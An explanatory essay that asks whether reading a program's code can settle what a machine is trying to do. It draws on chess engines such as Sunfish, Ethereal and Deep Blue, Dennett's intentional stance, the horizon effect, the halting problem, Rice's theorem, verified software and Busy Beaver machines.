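# Whether Inspectable Code Settles Questions About Machine Goals and Intentions

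## What does it mean to read a machine's whole program and ask what it is trying to do?

Anyone who has the file containing a computer's instructions can inspect all of them. The same is true of newer systems, in which long lists of numbers replace most of the instructions. Nobody can inspect a person or an animal so completely. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about how much such an inspection can establish. It can show which steps a machine carries out, but it is much less clear whether it could confirm or refute claims that the machine is trying to do something, has goals, or understands a situation.

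Two people can agree on how a program works and still disagree about what it is trying to do. *Sunfish*, for example, is a chess program written in Python whose code anyone can read. It is 131 lines long without comments and blank lines, and has a rating above 2000 on the chess website Lichess. Suppose two competent programmers read every line and agree on every detail. The program generates possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. One programmer concludes that the program is trying to win, while the other concludes that it is trying only to reach positions with high scores and that the wins are a by-product its users happen to like.

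Both readers have some support. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the number that a game program gives a position as an estimate of how the game will end, where a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. On that view, the number stands in for winning. The other reader can reply that the number is in the wrong units. In *How AlphaZero Wins*, Mackenzie notes that traditional chess programs give their assessments in material, such as White being 1.5 pawns ahead, but "we play chess to win games, not to win pawns". A third reader might reject both descriptions. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), holds that a computing machine "does not have wants or desires, all it does is follow its instructions". The three readers agree on every line of the code, and there is no more code to read that could settle their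 disagreement.

### Three things "transparent" can mean

All three readers would call the program transparent, but the word can mean at least three things: that the code is available, that a person can follow it, or that a person can predict from it what the machine will do.

Code can be available but almost impossible to follow. Toledo (2009), in *Toledo Nanochess*, published a complete chess program in 1,257 characters of C. Nearly all its names are single letters, and abbreviations replace the ordinary keywords. Toledo calls the code "extremely complicated" and later wrote a 170-page book explaining it.

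*Sunfish*, by contrast, is written to be clear, and a programmer who knows chess can follow its code, but its moves are hard to predict. In the sample game on its web page, the program examined 11,752 positions in 0.9 seconds before making its first move. Working through those positions by hand at one a minute would take more than eight days without sleep. *Position Paper* (2019), which discusses learned models that take the form of ordinary programs, makes the general point that one can understand the description of a program and still not find it easy to predict what happens when it runs.

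It is also possible to predict a program's moves without reading its code. Toledo reports two games between Nanochess and a rival program, Micromax, with each program playing White once. Toledo notes that no other games between them are possible from the normal starting position, because both programs are deterministic, meaning that the same situation always produces the same move. Anyone with a record of the two games could therefore predict every move of a rematch.

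Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model "simulatable" if a person could step through its every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton writes about the models that machine learning produces, but his observation that a model's size doesn't determine the work of running it also applies to chess programs. A decision tree may be enormous while any single path through it is short, whereas a chess program has very little text but does a great deal of work for each move. Lipton also denies that any type of model is inherently transparent, since an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

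Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. In one of her scientific examples, cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other users had missed. In another, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which reading the program would not reveal. A milder example is the chess program Sunfish. The *Sunfish* page reports that the same code gains about 250 rating points in fast games when run with PyPy, a quicker interpreter for Python. The program can then search more before time runs out, which can change its move, so the code alone does not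 determine what it will play.

Publishing a program makes it available, but whether someone can follow it or use it to predict the machine's behavior depends partly on who is reading. For this reason, Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* distinguishes transparency as a property of a system from transparency as a description of what a person is in a position to know. *How the machine thinks* lists secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning as three sources of opacity. Publication addresses secrecy and teaching addresses illiteracy, but neither does much about scale.

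### What there is to read

In this section, *source code* means a program's instructions as a person wrote them, in a language made to be read. *Weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network computes. A system's *mechanism* is the steps and parts that turn its inputs into outputs. Its *policy* is the complete rule for what it does in each situation, whatever mechanism produces that rule.

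The difference between mechanism and policy matters most. In principle, a book too large to print could list the move that *Sunfish* would choose in every chess position under fixed conditions. A machine that looked up its moves in this book would have the same policy as *Sunfish* but a completely different mechanism, because it would not search or score positions. People disagree about whether the two machines would also share a goal.

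In a hand-written search program, people wrote both the procedure for looking ahead and the evaluation function, which judges what that procedure finds. The mathematician Claude Shannon described this design in a 1950 paper without building a machine, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it shaped game programs for fifty years. The evaluation function uses criteria that a chess player would recognise. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) gives examples: a knight is worth three pawns, doubled pawns are a drawback, and a rook does well on an open file. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this design. The standard version of *Sunfish* does too, and its evaluation function is just a set of tables with a value for each kind of piece on each square.

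Nobody writes such criteria down for a trained neural network. Engineers write code that performs a long series of multiplications and additions, and a training procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the results by some measure, called the training objective. The best-known chess example is AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it with the handcrafted evaluation functions that experts had refined over several decades. AlphaZero's network learned from games the system played against itself. The system then won 28 and drew 72 of a hundred games against Stockfish, the strongest program of the day. It assesses positions in expected points, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. In Mackenzie's example, a position with a 40 per cent chance of a win and a 50 per cent chance of a draw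 is worth 1 × 0.40 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.65. The language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are also trained networks, but vastly larger.

Publishing a trained system's source code reveals relatively little about the decisions it makes. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) quotes Kroll and colleagues, who call machine learning "particularly ill-suited to source code analysis" because the decision rule emerges from the data. Publishing the weights reveals more, in a sense everything. Creel grants that someone with the weights and an input could trace the response of every artificial neuron in a small network. That person might still have no idea why the network classified a picture correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

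Some programs combine the two kinds. AlphaZero searches as well as evaluating positions, and an experimental version of Sunfish replaces the hand-written tables with a 1,207-byte network. This version evaluates positions better but is weaker at tactics because the network slows its search.

### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks what a machine is trying to do may want any of several kinds of information. An incident from Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov, in 1996, illustrates the differences fairly well. Early in the fifth game, Kasparov offered a draw. Deep Blue's human team declined, and Kasparov went on to win the match. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, team member Murray Campbell explained that the computer never accepts draws, although the people running it may.

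Predicting what a system will do is different from identifying its goal. Deep Blue, left to itself, was certain to refuse a draw and play on. But this refusal is poor evidence that it was determined to win, because a machine that accepts no draws would refuse one even in a hopeless position.

Another question is whose intention the action expressed. An intention here is an outcome that someone or something chose an action to bring about, as opposed to a side effect that was merely foreseen. The team chose to continue the fifth game. "We just made a decision," another member said. But the machine selected the moves that followed, so it is less obvious whose intention, if any, they expressed.

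Finally, one can ask whether the system understood anything. Kasparov had believed that a computer could not understand the long-term consequences of changing the pawn structure. In the first game of the match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way he thought required this understanding, and he wrote afterwards that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss Deep Blue in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are sure that the machine had no passion for chess, because people understood every detail of its code. They also write that a mind like Deep Blue's can behave as though it "wants to win". These claims are consistent because only the first is about feelings. In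 *Learning to Want*, another page of the supplement, they explain that an AI "wants" something, in their usage, if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes and adapts when obstacles appear. Soares had applied the same standard to chess in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, where he writes that a program that wins however its opponent moves reliably steers the board to checkmate, as though it had that goal inside it.

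In response to their book, Fortnow denied that computers want anything. The disagreement is only partly about the word "want". Fortnow knows the authors claim only that computers act as if they want things, and he objects to reasoning on that basis too, because he thinks it "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

### One chess computer, seen in three ways

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard description of this as-if reasoning. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that a person playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move.

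Taking the *physical stance* means predicting the computer's move from the machine's actual state and the laws of nature, by tracing the effects of the electrical input through the circuits until a move comes out. Doing this for a whole game would be "a pointless and herculean labor", though possible in principle. The stance is useful when something breaks, because only this stance lets one foresee a malfunction. It also lets one predict that the computer will make no move because nobody has plugged it in.

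Someone who follows a program's source code to predict the machine's move is taking the *design stance*. They ignore the physics and assume that each part will do its job. Dennett's examples of parts range in size from strategy-generators and consequence-testers, through multipliers and dividers, to transistors and switches. The prediction comes true as long as nothing breaks down.

Someone who takes the *intentional stance* also assumes that the design is good. A person playing against the machine assumes it has certain goals and information, then works out the most rational move given them. A player who leaves a rook where the machine's bishop can safely take it expects to lose the rook, and doesn't need to read the program to predict this. Such predictions fail when the machine's design has a weakness or when the person isn't good enough at chess to find the best move. They can still be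 useful. Dennett judged that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

The stances are compatible, so the same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett claims only that one can explain and predict the computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. Someone who prefers to speak of an "information-store" and "goal-specifications", he says, will arrive at the same predictions. Philosophers have long disputed whether having a goal involves anything more than behaving in a way that can be explained and predicted like this.

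To use the intentional stance, a person has to say what the machine's goals are. For chess, Dennett offers a weighted hierarchy of "checkmate, winning pieces, defense, etc." His list includes both checkmate, the outcome that the first reader of *Sunfish* had in mind, and winning pieces, the kind of advantage that the second reader found in the numbers. Either reader could use the stance with their chosen goal, and in most positions both would expect the same move.

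## What does the code of a hand-written chess program say about its goal?

The two readers of *Sunfish* disagreed about whether the program was trying to win or only to reach positions with high scores. One was thinking of the search and the other of the evaluation function. What the code shows about a goal depends largely on how the two fit together.

### How the program picks a move

The standard method is called minimax. Suppose a program has three legal moves, A, B and C, and its opponent has two possible replies to each. The program plays out all six sequences on an internal board and scores each resulting position in pawns from its own side, so +1 means it is roughly a pawn ahead.

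| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | −3.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| C | +4.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The opponent chooses the reply, so the program values each move at the lower of the two scores in its row: +0.2 for A, −3.0 for B and −1.0 for C. It then plays A, the move with the highest value. The +4.0 in the bottom row is the best score in the table, but it doesn't affect the choice because a competent opponent would never allow it. A deeper search alternates the same two steps, minimum and maximum, from the ends of the tree back to the current position.

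Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same choice with less work. Suppose the program goes through the table row by row. After the first row it has a move worth +0.2. The first reply to B then gives −3.0. Since the opponent can choose that reply, B cannot be worth more than −3.0, even if the other reply leads to checkmate, so the program skips the other reply. In the third row the +4.0 comes first and rules nothing out, so the program has to look at both replies. If it had started with the −1.0, it could have skipped the +4.0.

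The saving is small here but very large in a real game. Salamone, in an essay on chess engines, writes that pruning halves the exponent in the size of the search, and cites an analysis of 2.5 million games that found an average of about 31 possible moves per position. At that average, a search six half-moves deep, three for each side, would reach 31⁶ final positions, or about 888 million. Halving the exponent reduces this to 31³, or about 30,000. That is close to the best case, which occurs when the program happens to try the strongest moves first.

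In tic-tac-toe, a program can search every line to its end and score only wins, losses and draws. The two readers would have little to argue about, because the highest-scoring move leads to a forced win whenever one exists. Chess has far too many lines for this, so the program has to stop early and estimate how good each position is. The readers' disagreement begins with that estimate.

### What the scores are made of

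Ethereal, an open-source chess program by Andrew Grant, has unusually readable code. *Chess From Code*, by the chess blogger the_real_greco, goes through a version whose evaluation Grant wrote by hand, in a file about 1,000 lines long. Each kind of piece has one value for the beginning of the game and another for the end, roughly in hundredths of a pawn. A pawn is worth 105 at the beginning and 118 at the end, a knight 450 and 405, and a queen 1,295 and 1,380. Early in the game, winning a knight for three pawns is therefore a gain of 135 (450 − 315), before any adjustments.

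The adjustments make the file long. Ethereal changes a piece's value according to the square it stands on. It deducts points for a pawn with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files, pawns stacked on the same file, and pawns that have fallen behind the others. It adds points for a knight on a secure advanced square or a pawn that can safely step forward and threaten something. A reader needs little knowledge of chess to follow these rules.

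The words "penalty" and "bonus" appear in comments beside the code, as in "Penalty for each of our poorly supported pawns". Comments are notes for human readers, and the computer ignores them, so the program would play the same moves if Grant deleted every one. They are still good evidence of what Grant thought the numbers were for.

Grant also told the_real_greco that he had tried deducting points for three pawns of one colour on the same file, a well-known weakness, but left the penalty out because it made the program weaker. He therefore chose numbers by whether they helped win games, whatever chess manuals might recommend. Salamone describes the same practice at Stockfish, whose hand-written evaluation combined around 30 factors with weights set by a dedicated testing system. (Stockfish has since added a learned evaluation.) This supports the view that such programs are trying to win,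 since their numbers were chosen to win games. But the testing happened outside the program. Ethereal would run identically if Grant had found the same numbers by luck, and whether an author's reasons can become a program's goal is a separate question.

Ethereal's list of piece values gives the king a value of zero, because both sides always have a king and any value would cancel out. Programs usually handle checkmate in the search. When the search reaches a position in which the side to move has no legal move, it checks whether that side's king is under attack. If the king is not under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate and scores zero. If it is, the position is checkmate and gets a number larger than any sum of ordinary advantages, commonly reduced by the number of half-moves needed to get there. With a base of 30,000, a mate on the third half-move scores 29,997 and a mate on the fifth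 scores 29,995. The program therefore chooses the quicker mate when it is winning and the slower one when it is losing.

Without that subtraction, every forced mate within range would score 30,000. A program that could mate at once might instead play a quiet move that kept the mate available, because both moves would score the same. It might do this every turn, keeping the highest possible score without ever finishing the game. With the subtraction, high scores lead to actual checkmates, and someone reading the code can see this link between the score and the end of the game, at least within the reach of the search.

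Outside that reach the connection is looser. The_real_greco cites a theorem that Ernst Zermelo published in 1913: every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A perfect evaluation function would therefore report only mates and draws, never +1.50. The_real_greco concludes that an engine's evaluation has "nothing to do with the 'true' value" of a position. That seems too strong, since a program whose scores bore no relation to the eventual result would lose most of its games. But +1.50 is certainly a substitute for the true value, and a substitute can be inaccurate.

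### Three goals for the same code

A hand-written chess program has at least three possible goals: to win, to reach positions that score high at the depth it searches, and to return a legal move before its time runs out. The third matters because a player whose time runs out normally loses, however good the position is. Some of the code serves only this goal. One part generates only legal moves, and another stops the search when it has used its share of the clock.

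In most positions, all three descriptions fit the move that the program plays. But they don't all fit a type of mistake that programmers call the horizon effect, which Hans Berliner, a chess player and computer scientist, described in 1975. In Berliner's example, which Salamone reproduces, a black pawn attacks White's bishop, and if the bishop retreats, a second pawn attacks it and leaves it no escape. Instead of giving up the bishop, a program with a short search pushes one of its own pawns forward to threaten a knight. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop is still doomed.

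In a simplified example, a bishop counts as 3, a pawn counts as 1, and the program, playing White, searches four half-moves ahead. If the bishop retreats at once, the four half-moves are the retreat, an attack by Black's pawn, some other White move and the capture of the bishop, for a score of −3. If White pushes its own pawn first, the four are the push, Black's capture of that pawn, the bishop's retreat and the attack on it. The search stops there, with the bishop still on the board and a score of −1, so the program prefers to give up the pawn. On White's next turn, the search reaches two half-moves further and finds that White will lose the bishop as well, for a score of −4.

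The program can be described as failing to win or as succeeding at getting high scores. Salamone describes it the first way. He writes that the engine can "trick itself" into believing that the problem doesn't exist, and only something that was trying to save its bishop, or the game, could be tricked in this way. On the second view nothing went wrong, because the program searched for the best score four half-moves away and found it.

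Under the second description, the pawn push was also a failure if the goal is to have high scores over the course of the game, because the score fell to −4 soon afterwards. The move counts as a success only if the goal is the best score that this particular search can find from this position at this depth. A program that works as written always achieves that goal, because the description just restates the procedure, so nothing short of a malfunction could count as a mistake.

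Search depth causes a further difficulty. A search of six half-moves would have compared −3 with −4 and kept the pawn. Someone who thinks the program is trying to win can say that the deeper search pursues the same goal with better information, but someone who includes the depth in the goal has to say that a faster computer gives the program a different goal. Many programs don't have a fixed depth. They search to one depth, then start again one level deeper, and continue until the time for the move runs out, so on the second view their goal would change from move to move.

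One reply is that the first description makes sense of the mistake only by crediting the program with an aim that its calculation didn't serve on that occasion. The code contains a number that the program maximises, and that number was −1. Nothing else in the program recorded that the pawn was being wasted. Programmers treat the horizon effect as a fault and often extend the search along critical lines to reduce it, but this shows only what the programmers want.

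The third goal, making a legal move on time, doesn't explain the pawn push, because every alternative was also legal and on time. It does explain why the search stopped where it did, which neither of the other goals can do alone. In 1997, Deep Blue made a move that achieved only this third goal.

### Deep Blue's design, and its draws

Deep Blue was a very large hand-written program, part of which was built into hardware. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit its success to a single-chip chess search engine, several levels of parallel processing, a strong emphasis on search extensions, a complex evaluation function, and a database of grandmaster games. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the machine examined roughly 200 million positions per second, twice as many as the year before. At that speed, it could examine about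 36 billion positions in the three minutes it normally had for a move. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full time since August 1996 on testing it and improving its chess knowledge.

Even the complete design would not have determined every move. Hsu told Scientific American in 1996 that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position, because its processors searched in parallel.

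The 1996 machine never accepted a draw, as Campbell explained after the first match. A draw normally counts as zero, so judging by scores alone, a program that rates itself two pawns behind should accept one. But a draw offer is not a move on the board, and minimax compares only moves. In the fifth game of the 1997 match, Schaeffer and Plaat report, Kasparov had the better position, and many experts expected him to win. Deep Blue ignored his advancing pawn and forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side cannot escape. If the 1996 rule still applied, the machine would have refused a draw offer while playing for a draw on the board. Deep Blue had one rule for offers and a separate procedure for choosing moves, so knowing the program settles the question of motive here, though the same behaviour in a person might look like pride.

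### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match. On move 44, in an already lost position, Deep Blue made a strange rook move, and its team resigned after Kasparov's reply. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints the notes that grandmaster John Nunn wrote on the game in 1997. Nunn gives long variations for a rook check that would have made Kasparov work harder.

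The builders attribute the move to a bug. In Foo's radio programme *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), Campbell says that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, and "at the last second" switched to a completely different one. Hsu gives more detail in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted by a participant in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion with the chess programmer Hyatt. The same bug, related to how the program managed its time, had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training game. Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1.

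Hsu writes that Deep Blue played the losing move instead of prolonging the game "as it intended". The participant who copied out the sentence added in brackets, "what does this mean?!" The phrase may simply mean that the search had settled on one move and another part of the program sent out a different one. In that sense a machine can fail to do what it intended, and the code can show where the failure happened. The bug report does not address whether Deep Blue intended anything in a richer sense.

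The statistician Nate Silver gives a slightly different account in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In a passage that a reader copied onto the chessgames.com page *Deep Blue (Computer)*, he writes that the program could not select a move and fell back on a fail-safe that picked one at random. If so, the move fully met the third goal, since Deep Blue returned a legal move in time, but failed the other two. On Hsu's account, the program did have a move, and a fault in the timing code lost it. Hyatt first asked who would program a chess engine to choose a random move in any circumstances, but he accepted that the bug was real after seeing the quotations from Hsu. The relevant lines of code would show which version is right.

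According to the most popular version of the story, Kasparov took the bug for a sign of genius, lost his nerve and so lost the match. The claim that he thought the move must be "a sign of superior intelligence" is Silver's, and Boyd (2015) correctly attributes it to him. Campbell was more careful, telling Silver that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". He told Foo that his theory might not be true and that nobody would know unless Kasparov said so himself.

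Later accounts blurred some of these distinctions. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one of the designers as saying that Kasparov mistook the random move for a deeper strategy. Finley, writing about Silver's book in 2012, attributed a different move to the bug, which the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had called "incredibly refined" because it cut out any counterplay while Deep Blue was ahead. That description fits game 2, since Deep Blue was losing in game 1.

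Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that he had discussed the bug with Kasparov, who authorised him to reply that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play. Hyatt also calls the effect "idle speculation" and says he had never seen Kasparov say anything of the kind. Kasparov had a reputation to protect, so his denial isn't conclusive, but the only evidence against it is what Campbell himself called a guess. Inspecting Deep Blue couldn't help, because the dispute is about what Kasparov was thinking.

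### The refused pawns in game 2

Greengard confirmed that the second game shook Kasparov. In that game Kasparov set one of the traps he used against computers. He gave Deep Blue the chance to bring its queen forward and go after his pawns, which would have given his own pieces some freedom. Instead, Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns on its 36th move, and on its 37th it placed a bishop where it shut down Kasparov's position. He resigned eight moves later.

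Schaeffer and Plaat quote Kasparov as saying that the machine had turned down a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". He had already called the pawn sacrifice in the 1996 match "extremely human" in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. In 1997 he also suggested that people might have been choosing the machine's moves.

Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's records, and IBM refused during the match. Hoekenga (2007) writes in *Mind over Machine* that the company gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match ended. But in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an article for Time soon afterwards, Kasparov says he still hadn't received the complete printouts he had asked for. Both accounts could be right if the first printouts were incomplete. According to The Conversation, IBM released the detailed logs only after it had taken Deep Blue out of service.

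Hyatt reproduces the log for the 37th move. Deep Blue searched to increasing depths and at first ranked the queen move highest, with a score of 53 and then 55, presumably in hundredths of a pawn. One level deeper, the queen move's score dropped to 32. The program searched for a better move and found the bishop move, at 37. It had started on the next level when it ran out of time, with the timer at 199, apparently in seconds. Schaeffer and Plaat, who wrote before the logs were public, had put the thinking time at roughly 15 minutes.

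So a twentieth of a pawn decided the choice that had looked like a sense of danger. Hyatt has better evidence than the log, which a sceptic could say IBM had years to doctor. He gave the same position to his own program, Crafty, on later hardware. Crafty also began with the queen move, but its score fell after about six seconds, and by thirty seconds it had switched to the bishop move. If an unrelated program finds the move in the same way, a hidden grandmaster isn't needed to explain it.

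The 36th move is less clear. Nunn thought this was the remarkable move. He noted that most programs, including the commercial engines Fritz and Hiarcs, took the material "without hesitation", and asked whether Deep Blue had declined the material because of very deep analysis or "some subtle programming". Hyatt's log and his test with Crafty concern only the 37th move. Another participant in the discussion says later programs find both disputed moves but seem to need a long time to do so.

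Kasparov had another reason for suspicion. By Nunn's analysis, Deep Blue made a mistake on its second-to-last move that would have let Kasparov draw by perpetual check. Neither he nor the machine found the draw, and he resigned. Greengard describes Kasparov's bewilderment at an opponent that could "play like God, then play like an idiot" within a single game. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the consequences of the bishop move lay within Deep Blue's search horizon, while the perpetual check lay slightly beyond it. A limited search produces this kind of uneven play even when the player and its goal stay the same.

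The log doesn't show why Deep Blue came to rate the queen move lower. Schaeffer and Plaat say that the move won material but gave Kasparov significant compensation, and that Deep Blue weighed one against the other. Hyatt says that it didn't win a pawn and that Kasparov had miscalculated. On the first account the machine gave up material for safety, which is at least close to what Kasparov thought he saw, while on the second there was no material to give up. The log prints only one total for each line of play, and a total of 32 could arise either way.

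Hoekenga reports that Kasparov complained that the printouts showed the lines Deep Blue had considered but not why it chose one of them. Part of his request was fair. With the evaluation function and the final positions, an engineer could break the score of 32 down into amounts for pawns, king safety and so on, and settle Hyatt's disagreement with Schaeffer and Plaat.

That breakdown would be a list of numbers, and the bishop move would still have scored higher, 37 to 32. The drop from 55 to 32 shows a sense of danger if that means marking a tempting move down after seeing what the opponent could do in reply, but nothing in the list corresponds to unease, for anyone who thinks a sense of danger requires something like it. According to a column in The Independent, Deep Blue's line "has the effect of demoralising its opponent". "Effect" is the right word, because minimax assumes that the opponent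 will find the best reply the search can see, however he feels, so demoralising Kasparov was no part of the calculation.

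## Does reading a program tell you what it will do?

The disputes about Deep Blue concerned moves it had already made. Predicting what a program will do is harder, and for some very short programs nobody can do it, even when their purpose is obvious.

### A search that may never end

In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, numbers that only 1 and themselves divide exactly. For example, 10 is 3 + 7 and 100 is 3 + 97. This Python program looks for an exception:

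```
def is_prime(k):
    return k > 1 and all(k % d for d in range(2, k))
n = 4
while any(is_prime(p) and is_prime(n - p) for p in range(2, n - 1)):
    n += 2
print(n)
```

The first two lines test whether a number is prime. The rest starts at 4 and moves on to the next even number whenever it finds two primes that add up to the current one. If it reaches an even number with no such pair, it prints that number and stops.

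Nobody knows whether it will ever stop. According to Explaining Science (2019), a blog that updated its page on the conjecture in November 2026, computers have checked every even number up to four million trillion without finding an exception. A machine that checked a billion even numbers per second would need about 63 years to repeat the search, and the program above is far slower. Leonhard Euler called the conjecture "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it". The conjecture was still unproved in early December 2026.

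We can answer the question for a slightly different program. Suppose the first two lines accept any number with an odd number of prime factors, so that 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3) qualify as well as the primes. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two such numbers. The altered program will therefore run forever. Both versions are equally easy to read, but a reader of the original lacks a fact about prime numbers that the code doesn't contain.

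### What the theorems rule out

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will stop. No general method can do this for every program, a result that goes back to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has written a program H that takes any program and any input and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes a program P and uses H to check what P does when its input is P's own code. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own code, it therefore runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so nobody can write such a program.

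Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a property such as never returning an illegal chess move. The theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof turns a method for deciding the property into a method for solving the halting problem. Take a property that a program which never answers anything would lack, and a program G that has it. To find out whether some program P stops on some input, write a new program that first runs P on that input, throws away the result, and then does whatever G does. If P stops, the new program behaves exactly like G and has the property. If P doesn't stop, the new program never answers and lacks it. Anyone who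 could decide the property could therefore decide whether P stops. (If a program that never answers has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

Rice's theorem is about policies, in the sense used for *Sunfish* and the imaginary book of its moves. If having a goal depends only on policy, no general method can tell, for every program, whether it has that goal. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the text of a program, such as whether it contains a search routine. But because of the halting problem, no general method can answer some questions about mechanism either, such as whether a program ever runs its search routine.

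These results rule out a single method that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but they don't make the behaviour of any particular program unknowable. Programmers routinely use checkers that sometimes return "don't know", and other methods work for a restricted class of programs. We can easily tell that the table of moves in the previous section leads to a decision, because the procedure checks six positions and then stops.

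The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, and if it returns to an earlier one without new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, one could therefore decide whether any program stops on a given laptop by running it until it stops or repeats a state. But a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible states, a number with about 39 billion digits, so this method could require so much computation that the finite memory makes little practical difference.

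### Proofs about particular programs

The best-known verified software is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and showed, among other things, that every request to the kernel eventually finishes. No general method can prove that kind of fact for all programs, but the team could prove it for seL4 because they were dealing with one program and had designed it with the proof in mind. They also had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly.

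Such a proof establishes only the exact statement it proves. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, written in the proof-checking language Lean. It requires that the sum of two primes minus the target be zero, rather than that the primes add up to the target. For natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass for every even target from 6 upwards. All six of the checks that Karazoupis ran correctly accepted the proof as valid, although it did not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

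Someone therefore has to read the specification and judge whether it requires the right behavior. With enough work, a programmer could probably prove that *Sunfish* returns only legal moves, because the rules of chess define "legal". To prove that *Sunfish* is trying to win, the programmer would first have to define "trying to win", and the two readers of *Sunfish* would define it differently.

### How small an opaque program can be

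Turing machines, the simplified computers Turing described in a 1936 paper, show that even a very short program can be too hard for a reader to predict. In the version used here, the machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a small number of internal states. At each step it reads one cell. A table of rules then determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A machine with five states has only ten rules, two for each state.

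This is a complete five-state program:

`1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_1RZ0LA`

The five groups belong to states A to E, and each gives the rule for reading a 0 and then the rule for reading a 1. "1RB" means "write 1, move right, go to state B", and Z means stop. The program is 34 characters long, compared with 1,257 for Toledo's chess program, and someone can learn to read it in a few minutes. Started on a tape of zeros, it runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops, which few people would guess from the table.

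Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, but for decades nobody knew whether another five-state machine might run longer before stopping. The length of the longest such run is called the Busy Beaver value. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the value for five states is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which goes through 181,385,789 machines and decides whether each one stops. The proof assistant Coq checked all of it. The July 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's bulletin, *TMBR*, reports that Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the proof into Lean, except for two especially awkward machines, whose translations followed within eleven days.

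Knowing the Busy Beaver value for five-state machines, 47,176,870, is enough to solve the halting problem for those machines when they start on a blank tape. If one is still running after that many steps, which a laptop can complete in about a second, it will never stop. The same test would work for any number of states if someone knew the Busy Beaver value for that number. Since no method can solve the halting problem in general, no program can compute all of these values.

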